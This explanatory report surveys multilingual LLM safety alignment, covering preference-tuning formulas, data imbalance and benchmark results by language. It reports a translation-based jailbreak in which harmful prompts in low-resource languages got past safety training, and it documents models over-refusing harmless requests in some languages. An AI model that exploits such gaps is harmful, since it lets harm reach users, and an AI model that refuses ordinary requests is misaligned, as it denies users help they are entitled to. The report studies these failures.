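# Language-specific fine-tuning for fair and robust multilingual LLM alignment

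## What does it mean to align a model for a particular language?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Alignment is the training that turns this program into an assistant that follows instructions, gives helpful answers and declines harmful requests. Developers do most of this training with English examples, although people use the models in many other languages. Under language-specific fine-tuning, developers would instead provide alignment training for each language rather than rely on English training to carry over. Researchers disagree about how well it carries over, and therefore about how useful the extra training is.

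### From text prediction to alignment

Training starts with pre-training, which adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make each actual next token in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web, more probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model's grammar, vocabulary and knowledge in Swahili or German come mainly from this stage, but its habit of answering requests does not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.

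OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps that became the standard recipe for alignment. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hired contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to reproduce those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer as a human rater would. Finally, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers with high scores. Although these datasets were small, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

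The prompts used to train InstructGPT were mostly in English, and a team of 40 contractors labelled the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. They also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although those languages were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This is an early observation of cross-lingual transfer, where behaviour trained in one language appears in another.

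Getting from rankings to scores requires some assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the probability of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer that raters preferred and y⁻ the answer they rejected. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; if one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

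Reinforcement learning then maximises the score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it has seen. The procedure is costly and often unstable, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. They showed that for the best possible model under this objective, the score of an answer equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and the training loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) becomes:

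L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model, assigns to it. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and E is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset.

Suppose a prompt asks for help in emptying a neighbour's bank account. The preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies. Let the reference copy give the refusal a probability of 0.10 and the compliant answer 0.20, and let β be 0.5. (Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios affect the loss.) Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training moves the two probabilities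 to 0.20 and 0.10, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, σ rises to 0.667 and the loss falls to 0.405. If training instead moves them in the wrong direction, to 0.05 and 0.40, the loss rises to 1.099. DPO also weights the correction by the size of the mistake, so this last case would get twice the weight of the good one.

Language affects preference tuning through the dataset and the reference copy, since neither formula refers to a language. The average E covers only the collected pairs, so if none are in Hausa, no term of the loss acts directly on the probability of a Hausa refusal. That probability can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for every language, but the formulas don't guarantee that it changes in the right direction. The reference copy matters because a model that barely learned Hausa in pre-training still has that weakness when preference tuning starts.

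### How English-heavy the material is

Researchers call a language high-resource if there is a lot of digital text in it for training models, and low-resource if there is little. English, Mandarin and Spanish are high-resource. The number of speakers doesn't reliably indicate how much text is available. Telugu and Swahili each have tens of millions of speakers, but the safety literature treats both as under-resourced.

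Model developers seldom publish the language make-up of their pre-training text, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it from the models' output. Takase and Honda had several downloadable models generate 100,000 random sequences each and identified the language of every sequence. They estimated that English makes up 73.4% of the training text for Alibaba's Qwen 3, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 92.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with 43.0% of their sample of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages outside Common Crawl's top ten together make up 15.3% of the archive but an estimated 1.0% of Qwen 3's training text. The method is rough, and they checked it against the published figures for Llama 2 with a rank correlation (0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes), which tests whether the languages are in the right order but not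 whether their shares are accurate.

The evidence on alignment data comes from counts of public datasets, which leave out whatever companies collect privately. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review that runs to December 2024, found that 113 (78.5%) of 144 open datasets for testing or improving model safety were in English only and another ten were in Chinese only. In October 2026, *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) still described SFT datasets as "overwhelmingly English-centric". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists several dozen preference-tuning methods, all but a handful of which had been studied only in English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audited 21 public post-training datasets for forms that differ between American and British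 English, and found that 76% of the occurrences were American, rising to 87% in the safety-preference data.

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of the research in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", and annotated nearly 300 publications by hand. They dropped the roughly 28% that were unrelated to LLM safety. In the rest, English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, so the gap widened even as work on other languages grew.

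Other languages appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper covering about 30 languages, which left little room for anything specific to Afrikaans. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never mentioned that they studied English, whereas every paper on another language named it. Yong and colleagues also examined the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a published system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, and the reports for 5 described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

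By its own account, the survey misses machine-learning conferences and unreviewed papers, and it stops in 2024. Work has picked up since then. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) found 50 studies on their narrower subject, many of them from 2025 and 2026. But those were the only relevant studies among roughly 1,500 search results, and they report that African languages in particular still have few safety benchmarks.

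### Language-specific data and language-specific weights

The phrase "language-specific fine-tuning" can refer to language-specific data or language-specific weights, and the literature often conflates them. Language-specific data are alignment examples in languages such as Hindi or Italian, which may all go into training one model that serves everybody. Language-specific weights are parameters that developers tune for one language and use only for that language. A finding about the data does not settle anything about the weights, so showing that Italian examples improve a shared model's Italian does not support building a separate Italian model.

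Meta used both separate and shared weights in developing Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta split off a copy of the model partway through pre-training, continued training it on a mix that was 90% multilingual, and aligned it. Meta used this separate "expert" to help collect better human annotations in languages other than English, then included those annotations in the training data for the ordinary, shared Llama 3.

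The least expensive option for developers is to align a model only in English and rely on that alignment transferring to other languages. The next least expensive is to translate existing English datasets, which keeps one shared model and changes only the data. *Pragyaan* (2025), a project on data for Indian languages, lists translation as one of three established ways to go beyond English, along with filling in templates and writing examples by hand. Meta mostly avoided machine-translated data for Llama 3, citing unnatural phrasing and the risk of cultural, gender and name bias. It made an exception for mathematical reasoning, where the language is simple. Translated reasoning data made up 34.6% of its multilingual SFT set, compared with 2.4% for human annotations.

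Natively written data costs more than translated data because speakers of the language have to compose the prompts, the answers or both. Some data falls between the two. For their collection of 502,818 examples in five European languages, Baiamonte and colleagues translated some datasets and regenerated others, including those for conversation and safety, where they judged translation insufficient. For the Italian and German safety data, they gave a model English prompts as seeds and had it compose culturally appropriate questions in the target language, which people then reviewed and corrected.

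Adapters allow a model's weights to differ by language. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while the main model stays frozen. A common variant, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 for it holds 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A developer could therefore keep one base model and swap in a Thai or a Yoruba adapter as needed. An adapter can also be shared across languages. For example, CultureGuard, one of the systems that Lemofouet and colleagues review, used LoRA to train a single safety filter on data from nine languages. Soteria, in the same review, comes closer to language-specific weights. It finds the attention heads (components that relate the tokens of a text to each other) responsible for harmful output in a given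 language and modifies only those.

The most language-specific approach is to build a separate model for each language, and Japanese has several. According to Takase and Honda, Llama-3.1-Swallow started from Meta's model and was further pre-trained on 210 billion Japanese tokens before instruction tuning. Sarashina2.2 was instead trained from scratch with a large share of Japanese text. Such models differ from a shared model in their knowledge of the language as well as in their alignment, so a better score for one of them is weak evidence about the effect of alignment data.

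### Two error rates

Safety alignment can fail in two ways, so comparing these options requires two measures. The unsafe-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A model can reach 0% on the first measure by refusing everything, which makes it useless, or on the second by answering everything.

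A study can miss differences between languages if it measures only unsafe answers or only refusals of harmless prompts. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 5 of 100 harmful prompts in both English and Kazakh, but refuse 4 of 100 harmless prompts in English and 50 of 100 in Kazakh. A study that measured only unsafe answers would find no difference, even though Kazakh speakers would get no help with half of their ordinary questions.

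A plain refusal rate on risky prompts is even harder to interpret. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 28.2% of 5,717 prompts written natively in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers. The other 71.8% of answers were not necessarily unsafe, since a good reply to a distressed teenager may be a careful answer rather than a refusal. Refusals can also increase without preventing harmful answers, as happened in a study of 12 Indian languages, summarised by Lemofouet and colleagues, when prompts demanded output in a fixed format. And in a language that a model handles badly, some replies will be too confused to help anyone do harm, which lowers the unsafe-answer rate for a reason unrelated to alignment.

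A model with a better average across languages can also have a worse score in its weakest language. Yong and colleagues took older published results for ten languages and reported each model's lowest harmlessness score (higher is safer) alongside its average. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower minimum (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

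## Are aligned models less safe in languages other than English?

Many aligned models give unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English, but some current models show almost no difference and a few are less safe in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 raised GPT-4's unsafe-answer rate from under 1% to 79% by translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages. Measurements from 2026 show much smaller gaps, but they use different prompts and scoring rules, so we can't tell exactly how far the gap has narrowed.

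### Unsafe answers and refusals in current models

Some commercial models now get perfect scores on multilingual safety tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark from July, compares the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both. The other 12 models lost 0.03 on average in the four-language set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models gained 0.03. Since the larger set includes the English prompts, these figures understate the difference between English and the other three languages. If each language supplies a quarter of the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.49 in those three. Harder prompts might still reveal a gap in the two models with perfect scores.

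Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight downloadable models in far more languages, 60 in total, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public English test set. Models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the researchers replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks, had a model translate the rest, and filled the blanks in the target language. Using several fillings and paraphrases for each request produced more than 170,000 prompts. They also filled the same blanks with harmless words to measure how often the models refused harmless requests. A separate model judged the answers.

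The table gives the results in per cent. The first column of figures is for the original English requests, the second for English prompts built from the templates, and the third for the average of the translations.

| Model | Unsafe, original English | Unsafe, English template | Unsafe, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
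| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Safety tests in English can miss unsafe behavior in other languages. Olmo, a fully open model, refused every original English request but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama's unsafe-answer rate fell from 13.0% on the original requests to 5.3% on the translated prompts. Its 8.0% rate on English requests reworded with templates is a fairer baseline, because the translated prompts come from the same templates. Almost two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from the rewording. Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, had a higher unsafe-answer rate after translation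 in its 70-billion-parameter version than in its 8-billion one.

The direction of the gap can also depend on the prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test in 44 languages with 500 requests from WildGuardMix, another public collection. Olmo was again less safe after translation (10.7%, against 4.1% for the English templates), and Llama was again safer (5.6% against 11.9%). But Gemma, which had been slightly safer after translation on HarmBench, was now less safe (3.2% against 1.6%).

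On HarmBench, Llama is safer on average in other languages than in English, but its results vary widely. It gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of prompts in English, compared with 0.4% in Dutch, 0.5% in Spanish, 14.5% in Japanese, 15.7% in Nepali and 16.0% in Yoruba. Its rate was higher than in English in 15 of the 59 other languages. The amount of digital text in a language only loosely predicts these differences. Olmo did well in French (2.4%) and Chinese (3.0%) and badly in Bengali (25.1%), as one might expect, but it also did much worse in Greek (24.4%) than in Amharic (7.8%), which has less digital text.

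The over-refusal rates explain part of this variation. Llama refused 27.8% of the harmless prompts in Dutch, compared with 0.7% in English and Japanese and 0.3% in Yoruba, so its low unsafe-answer rate in Dutch comes at least partly from refusing more prompts of all kinds. Apertus-v1.5 refused 33.0% of harmless prompts in English and none in Hausa, while its unsafe-answer rate rose from 0.3% in English to 11.1% in Hausa. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, had low unsafe-answer rates in every language but refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

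Qwen3.5 largely avoided both errors. In every language, it gave unsafe answers to at most 1.2% of the HarmBench prompts and refused at most 8.8% of their harmless counterparts. A model can therefore do reasonably well on both measures in all 60 languages, at least on direct requests like these. On the WildGuardMix prompts, which are longer and often involve role-play, Qwen3.5 still gave almost no unsafe answers, but it refused 17.0% of the harmless prompts.

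All these over-refusal rates may be too high. When fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because the prompt still sounded harmful. The review covered Chinese and ten European languages, with one or two reviewers for each, so no Yoruba or Hausa speaker has checked the prompts behind the most extreme results. The prompt templates are also filled in mostly with generic terms, and adding local names and groups exposes some more failures.

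Prompts designed to resemble harmful requests provoke more refusals than everyday questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu (eight of about 400), 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. Over-refusal was therefore a minor problem for medical questions, even in the worst case.

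Smaller studies mostly find a gap, including in a well-resourced European language. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared English and Italian in small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and most of the models were less safe in Italian. To close the gap, they tried changing the instructions given to the model, which generally helped, and supervised fine-tuning, which had inconsistent effects. English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse, while fine-tuning in both languages repeatedly did worse than other methods. Their results support testing in each language, but they don't show that adding Italian safety data is a reliable fix.

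Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small test on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts but to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern on average in the larger study, so the result for one Llama model doesn't carry over to another. Gaikwad's significance test gives p = 0.0013, but it treats the 375 answers as independent even though they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. The individual rates are even less certain. The highest rate for Yoruba, 24%, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

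### Separating the causes of unsafe answers

A model may give an unsafe answer because it is unsafe in every language, because the prompt is difficult in every language, or because something goes wrong only when a particular prompt appears in a particular language. An unsafe-answer rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together from the record of who answered which questions correctly. In this study, the models are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

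Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them with four settings for how randomly the model picks its words. This gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million answers. The probability that configuration j gives a safe answer to prompt i in language L is:

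P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ turns a difference into a probability. Four parameters do most of the work:

- θ is the configuration's general ability to answer safely.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond what β and γ predict.

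Of the remaining two parameters, δ adjusts for a configuration being better or worse in a given language than its general ability suggests, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safe configurations from unsafe ones. γ, τ and δ are all zero in English, which makes it the reference language.

In an invented example with α = 1 and δ = 0, a model with θ = 2.5 receives a prompt with β = 0.5. The table shows how its chance of giving a safe answer changes as other values vary.

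| Case | Difference inside σ | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 88% |
| English, weaker model (θ = 1.0) | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| English, harder prompt (β = 2.0) | 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Swahili (γ = 0.5) | 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Swahili, with a problem in this prompt (τ = 2.0) | 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 | 38% |

The weaker model and the harder prompt both give 62%, so distinguishing them requires the full set of results. A weak model does badly on most prompts, while most models do badly on a hard prompt. If all models get worse on all prompts in Swahili, the estimate of γ rises. If they get worse on only one Swahili prompt, the estimate of τ for that prompt rises instead.

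Raising τ for every Swahili prompt would still have the same effect as raising γ. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that keeps τ near zero unless the data clearly support a different value. Their simulations showed that this selection can fail if many prompts are harder in translation and few are easier. The τ estimates therefore depend on which prompts are assumed to be comparable, although they were stable when the researchers split the data in half.

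Prompt-specific problems were most common in the two lowest-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the group of 40 were harder than in English after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were among the worst affected, while prompts about discrimination were less affected. A developer could use such results to look for combinations of topic and language that need repair, which a single rate for Swahili would not identify.

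Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. They include all 16 from xAI's Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic's Claude. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models more often had their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok seemed safer in low-resource languages than in English, but obvious failures to understand the prompts explain little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues removed the answers that showed such failures, along with requests that the provider had blocked. This raised the rate of unsafe answers in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate of 22.3% after the same correction.

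Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 22 results are not independent. With one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English, almost the same share but from a much smaller sample. Most of these six were also small or older models. On XSafety, a second multilingual test set, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations. The reversal therefore appears on both sets of prompts, but which models show it depends partly on the set.

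### How measurement errors distort the gap

Translation can change the request itself. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail, whose prompts are supposed to have been translated by native speakers. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66. In one Bengali prompt, a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. A model that answers the Bengali question may be behaving sensibly, but its answer would count as a safety failure in a comparison with the English original.

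Poor translations had higher τ values on average than good ones (0.58 against 0.13), so translation errors tended to make models look less safe outside English. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations seem to explain some of the most extreme results, but not the overall gap. A model also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, so some refusals counted as safe may be over-refusals.

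Incoherent answers are a bigger problem in languages that a model handles poorly, and the way researchers count them can change the measured unsafe-answer rate. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in Igbo. It refuses 60, gives harmful help in 10 cases and replies with nonsense to the other 30. The unsafe-answer rate is 10% if the researchers count nonsense as safe, 14% if they leave it out and 40% if they count everything except a refusal as a failure.

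Researchers differ on how to score incoherent and repetitive answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge model to classify them as safe, whereas Zhang and colleagues treated them as missing data. Neuwinger and colleagues removed unusable output, including answers stuck in repetition, from their WildGuardMix results. The choice matters for individual languages. Apertus-70B got stuck in repetition on most of the Amharic prompts, so its Amharic score describes only its answers to the rest.

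*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, counts off-target and incoherent answers separately from unsafe ones. The combined share of all these answers was higher in the lower-resource languages, a pattern that was less clear from either figure alone. Models also refused many of the harmless prompts, often close to 50%, but English and the African languages differed more clearly in how often models gave off-target answers. An over-refusal rate doesn't count these answers, even though they are as useless as a refusal to the person asking.

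Several other projects separate safety from language ability. *AfriGuard* (2026) rates each answer once for safety and once for language quality, so that a muddled refusal and a fluent harmful answer get different results. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also checks whether the model replies in the language of the prompt, on the grounds that an unsafe-answer rate alone is insufficient. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed alternatives instead of assessing written answers. This removes the effect of bad grammar, but the alternative with the highest probability may not match what the model would write to a user.

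Some test prompts can also make a model look safe when it is merely unable to comply. Gaikwad initially included requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Llama-3.1-8B complied in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so it would have looked safer in Yoruba because of its poor command of the language. Gaikwad dropped these prompts from the reported results.

Most studies rely on a judge model, because paying speakers of dozens of languages to read thousands of harmful answers is expensive. The judge may share the weaknesses the study is trying to measure, and its safety training can prevent it from judging harmful answers. In an early trial for *AfriGuard*, with 50 prompts per language, up to 70% of the judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked.

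A judge that works well on average can also work less well in a particular language. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 300 answers against the judge, GPT-5.2, and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 in English but 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese and 0.74 in Javanese. It was 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but the checkers relied on Google Translate for those languages, which makes the figures less reassuring. With only 30 answers per language, chance could also explain some of the differences.

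Changing the judge can shift results by as much as changing the language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe-answer rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That increase is larger than the gap between English and the translated average for several models in Neuwinger and colleagues' table. If a judge made the same error in every language, the measured gap would still be correct even though the rates were wrong. The lower agreement in some languages suggests that the error sometimes varies by language.

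Errors in judging can change a ranking, as they did in a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), judge models agreed moderately with native speakers about grammar (a rank correlation of 0.46) but hardly at all about how good the Bashkir was (0.16, not statistically significant). On the quality of the Bashkir, the judges ranked an adapted GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer model that the native speakers preferred. The study didn't test judgments of safety, which may be easier to make. Still, its results support the recommendation in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) that researchers validate a judge separately in each language.

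Researchers can test for some of these errors. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures the downsides of safety alignment for users of different languages, scored its translations automatically and found quality differences too small to explain its results. It then had the answers translated back into English and judged again. The average results barely changed, although the correlation between the old and new scores for individual answers was about 0.8. Judging answers in their original language therefore probably did not create the overall gap, but individual scores were less reliable than the average. Back-translation can also hide problems, because a translation system may tidy up an answer that a native speaker would find incoherent.

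Averages over models can be as misleading as averages over languages. English had the highest unsafe-answer rate in Zhang and colleagues' pooled data, mainly because of Grok, although many of the other models were safer in English. *Lumen-bench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's results in English with the same model's results in other languages. It tests 30 models that can use software tools, so an unsafe response may be an action as well as text. Under one system prompt, 14 models committed more violations in Hindi than in English, four committed fewer and 12 were level. In Portuguese, 14 committed more and five fewer. The original scenarios were written in Portuguese, so bad translation into Portuguese can't explain that result. The gap did not appear for every language and prompt, and where it did, about half of the models were at least as safe in the other language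 as in English.

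## Why would alignment learned in English weaken in another language?

A model aligned mainly in English can fail in another language for at least three reasons, each of which implies a different remedy. It may be too weak in the language to interpret a request. It may detect that a request is harmful but still not refuse, because training tied refusal more firmly to English prompts than to others. Researchers often call this a routing failure. Finally, the request may involve a local harm that the English data never covered, such as a slur or a kind of fraud known mostly in one country.

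| Explanation | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor comprehension | The model can't work out what the request means | More pre-training text in the language |
| Routing failure | The model registers the harm but doesn't refuse | Alignment data in the language, or a correction to the model's internal signals |
| Local harm | The English data never covered this kind of harm | New content written for the place |

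Ordinary safety data in Hausa would mainly help with a routing failure. A few thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model much Hausa, and if developers translate them from English, they won't include harms specific to Nigeria.

Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the rate of unsafe answers, so they have examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Each layer of a model (Llama-3.1-8B has 32) represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If harmful and harmless prompts end up in different regions of that space, the model has information it could use to refuse the harmful ones.

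### Signs of poor comprehension

A model that understands a prompt poorly tends to give a confused or off-target answer. In *TukaBench*, switching from English to African-language prompts mainly increased such answers. Refusals became less common, while the unsafe-answer rate rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others. Amharic and Hausa have similar amounts of digital text, but Amharic prompts led to far more off-target answers. The unsafe-answer rate was not consistently higher in Amharic than in Hausa.

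Exam scores also suggest that some models understand very little of these languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%. The models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. The exam tests knowledge as well as language, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can't follow a simple request. But these are three of the models researchers most often use to study multilingual refusal, and their weak grasp of low-resource languages complicates most of the evidence below.

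### Verma and Bharadwaj's case for language-specific fine-tuning

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, concluded from the activations of seven models that multilingual alignment needs language-specific fine-tuning. They reasoned that alignment should push the activations of harmful and harmless text apart, so if it pushes them less far apart in Hindi than in English, it has had less effect in Hindi.

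To test this, they recorded each model's final-layer activations for 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences in each of four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and German). Where a developer had published a model both before and after alignment, they compared the two versions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which the activations vary most, and measured how well the toxic and non-toxic sentences separated in those dimensions.

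One of their measures is between-class variance, expressed as a share of all the variation:

between-class share = variance between the groups / (variance between the groups + variance within the groups)

Suppose one number describes each sentence's activations. Before alignment, three harmless sentences have the values 1, 2 and 3, and three harmful ones have 2, 3 and 4. The group averages are 2 and 3. Each is 0.5 from the overall average of 2.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.5² = 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.67, so the between-class share is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.67), or 27%. If alignment moves the harmful sentences to 6, 7 and 8, the variance between the groups rises to 6.25, the variance within them stays the same, and the share rises to 90%.

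The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two distributions overlap. If p and q are the distributions of harmless and harmful text, it is:

D = −ln ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) dz

The integral measures how much the distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical, which gives a distance of 0, and it approaches 0 as they separate. For two bell curves with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², the distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²). If we treat the groups in the example as bell curves, the distance rises from 0.19 before alignment to 4.69 after it, and the overlap falls from 0.83 to 0.01. Unlike the between-class share, this distance can also grow when one group becomes more spread out than the other, even if their averages don't change.

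In Llama-2, alignment raised the between-class share in English from 0.81% to 61.20%, an increase of 60.39 percentage points. The increase was 26.85 points in German, 19.98 in Hindi and 10.09 in Chinese. These figures use only two dimensions, which captured about half of the variation in English, so Verma and Bharadwaj compared all the models using ten. The table shows the Bhattacharyya distance before and after alignment for the five chat models with both versions available.

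| Model | English | Hindi | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.04 → 2.59 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.19 → 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.30 → 0.84 | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.11 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.13 → 0.21 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.17 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.15 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.21 → 1.16 | 1.24 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.23 |

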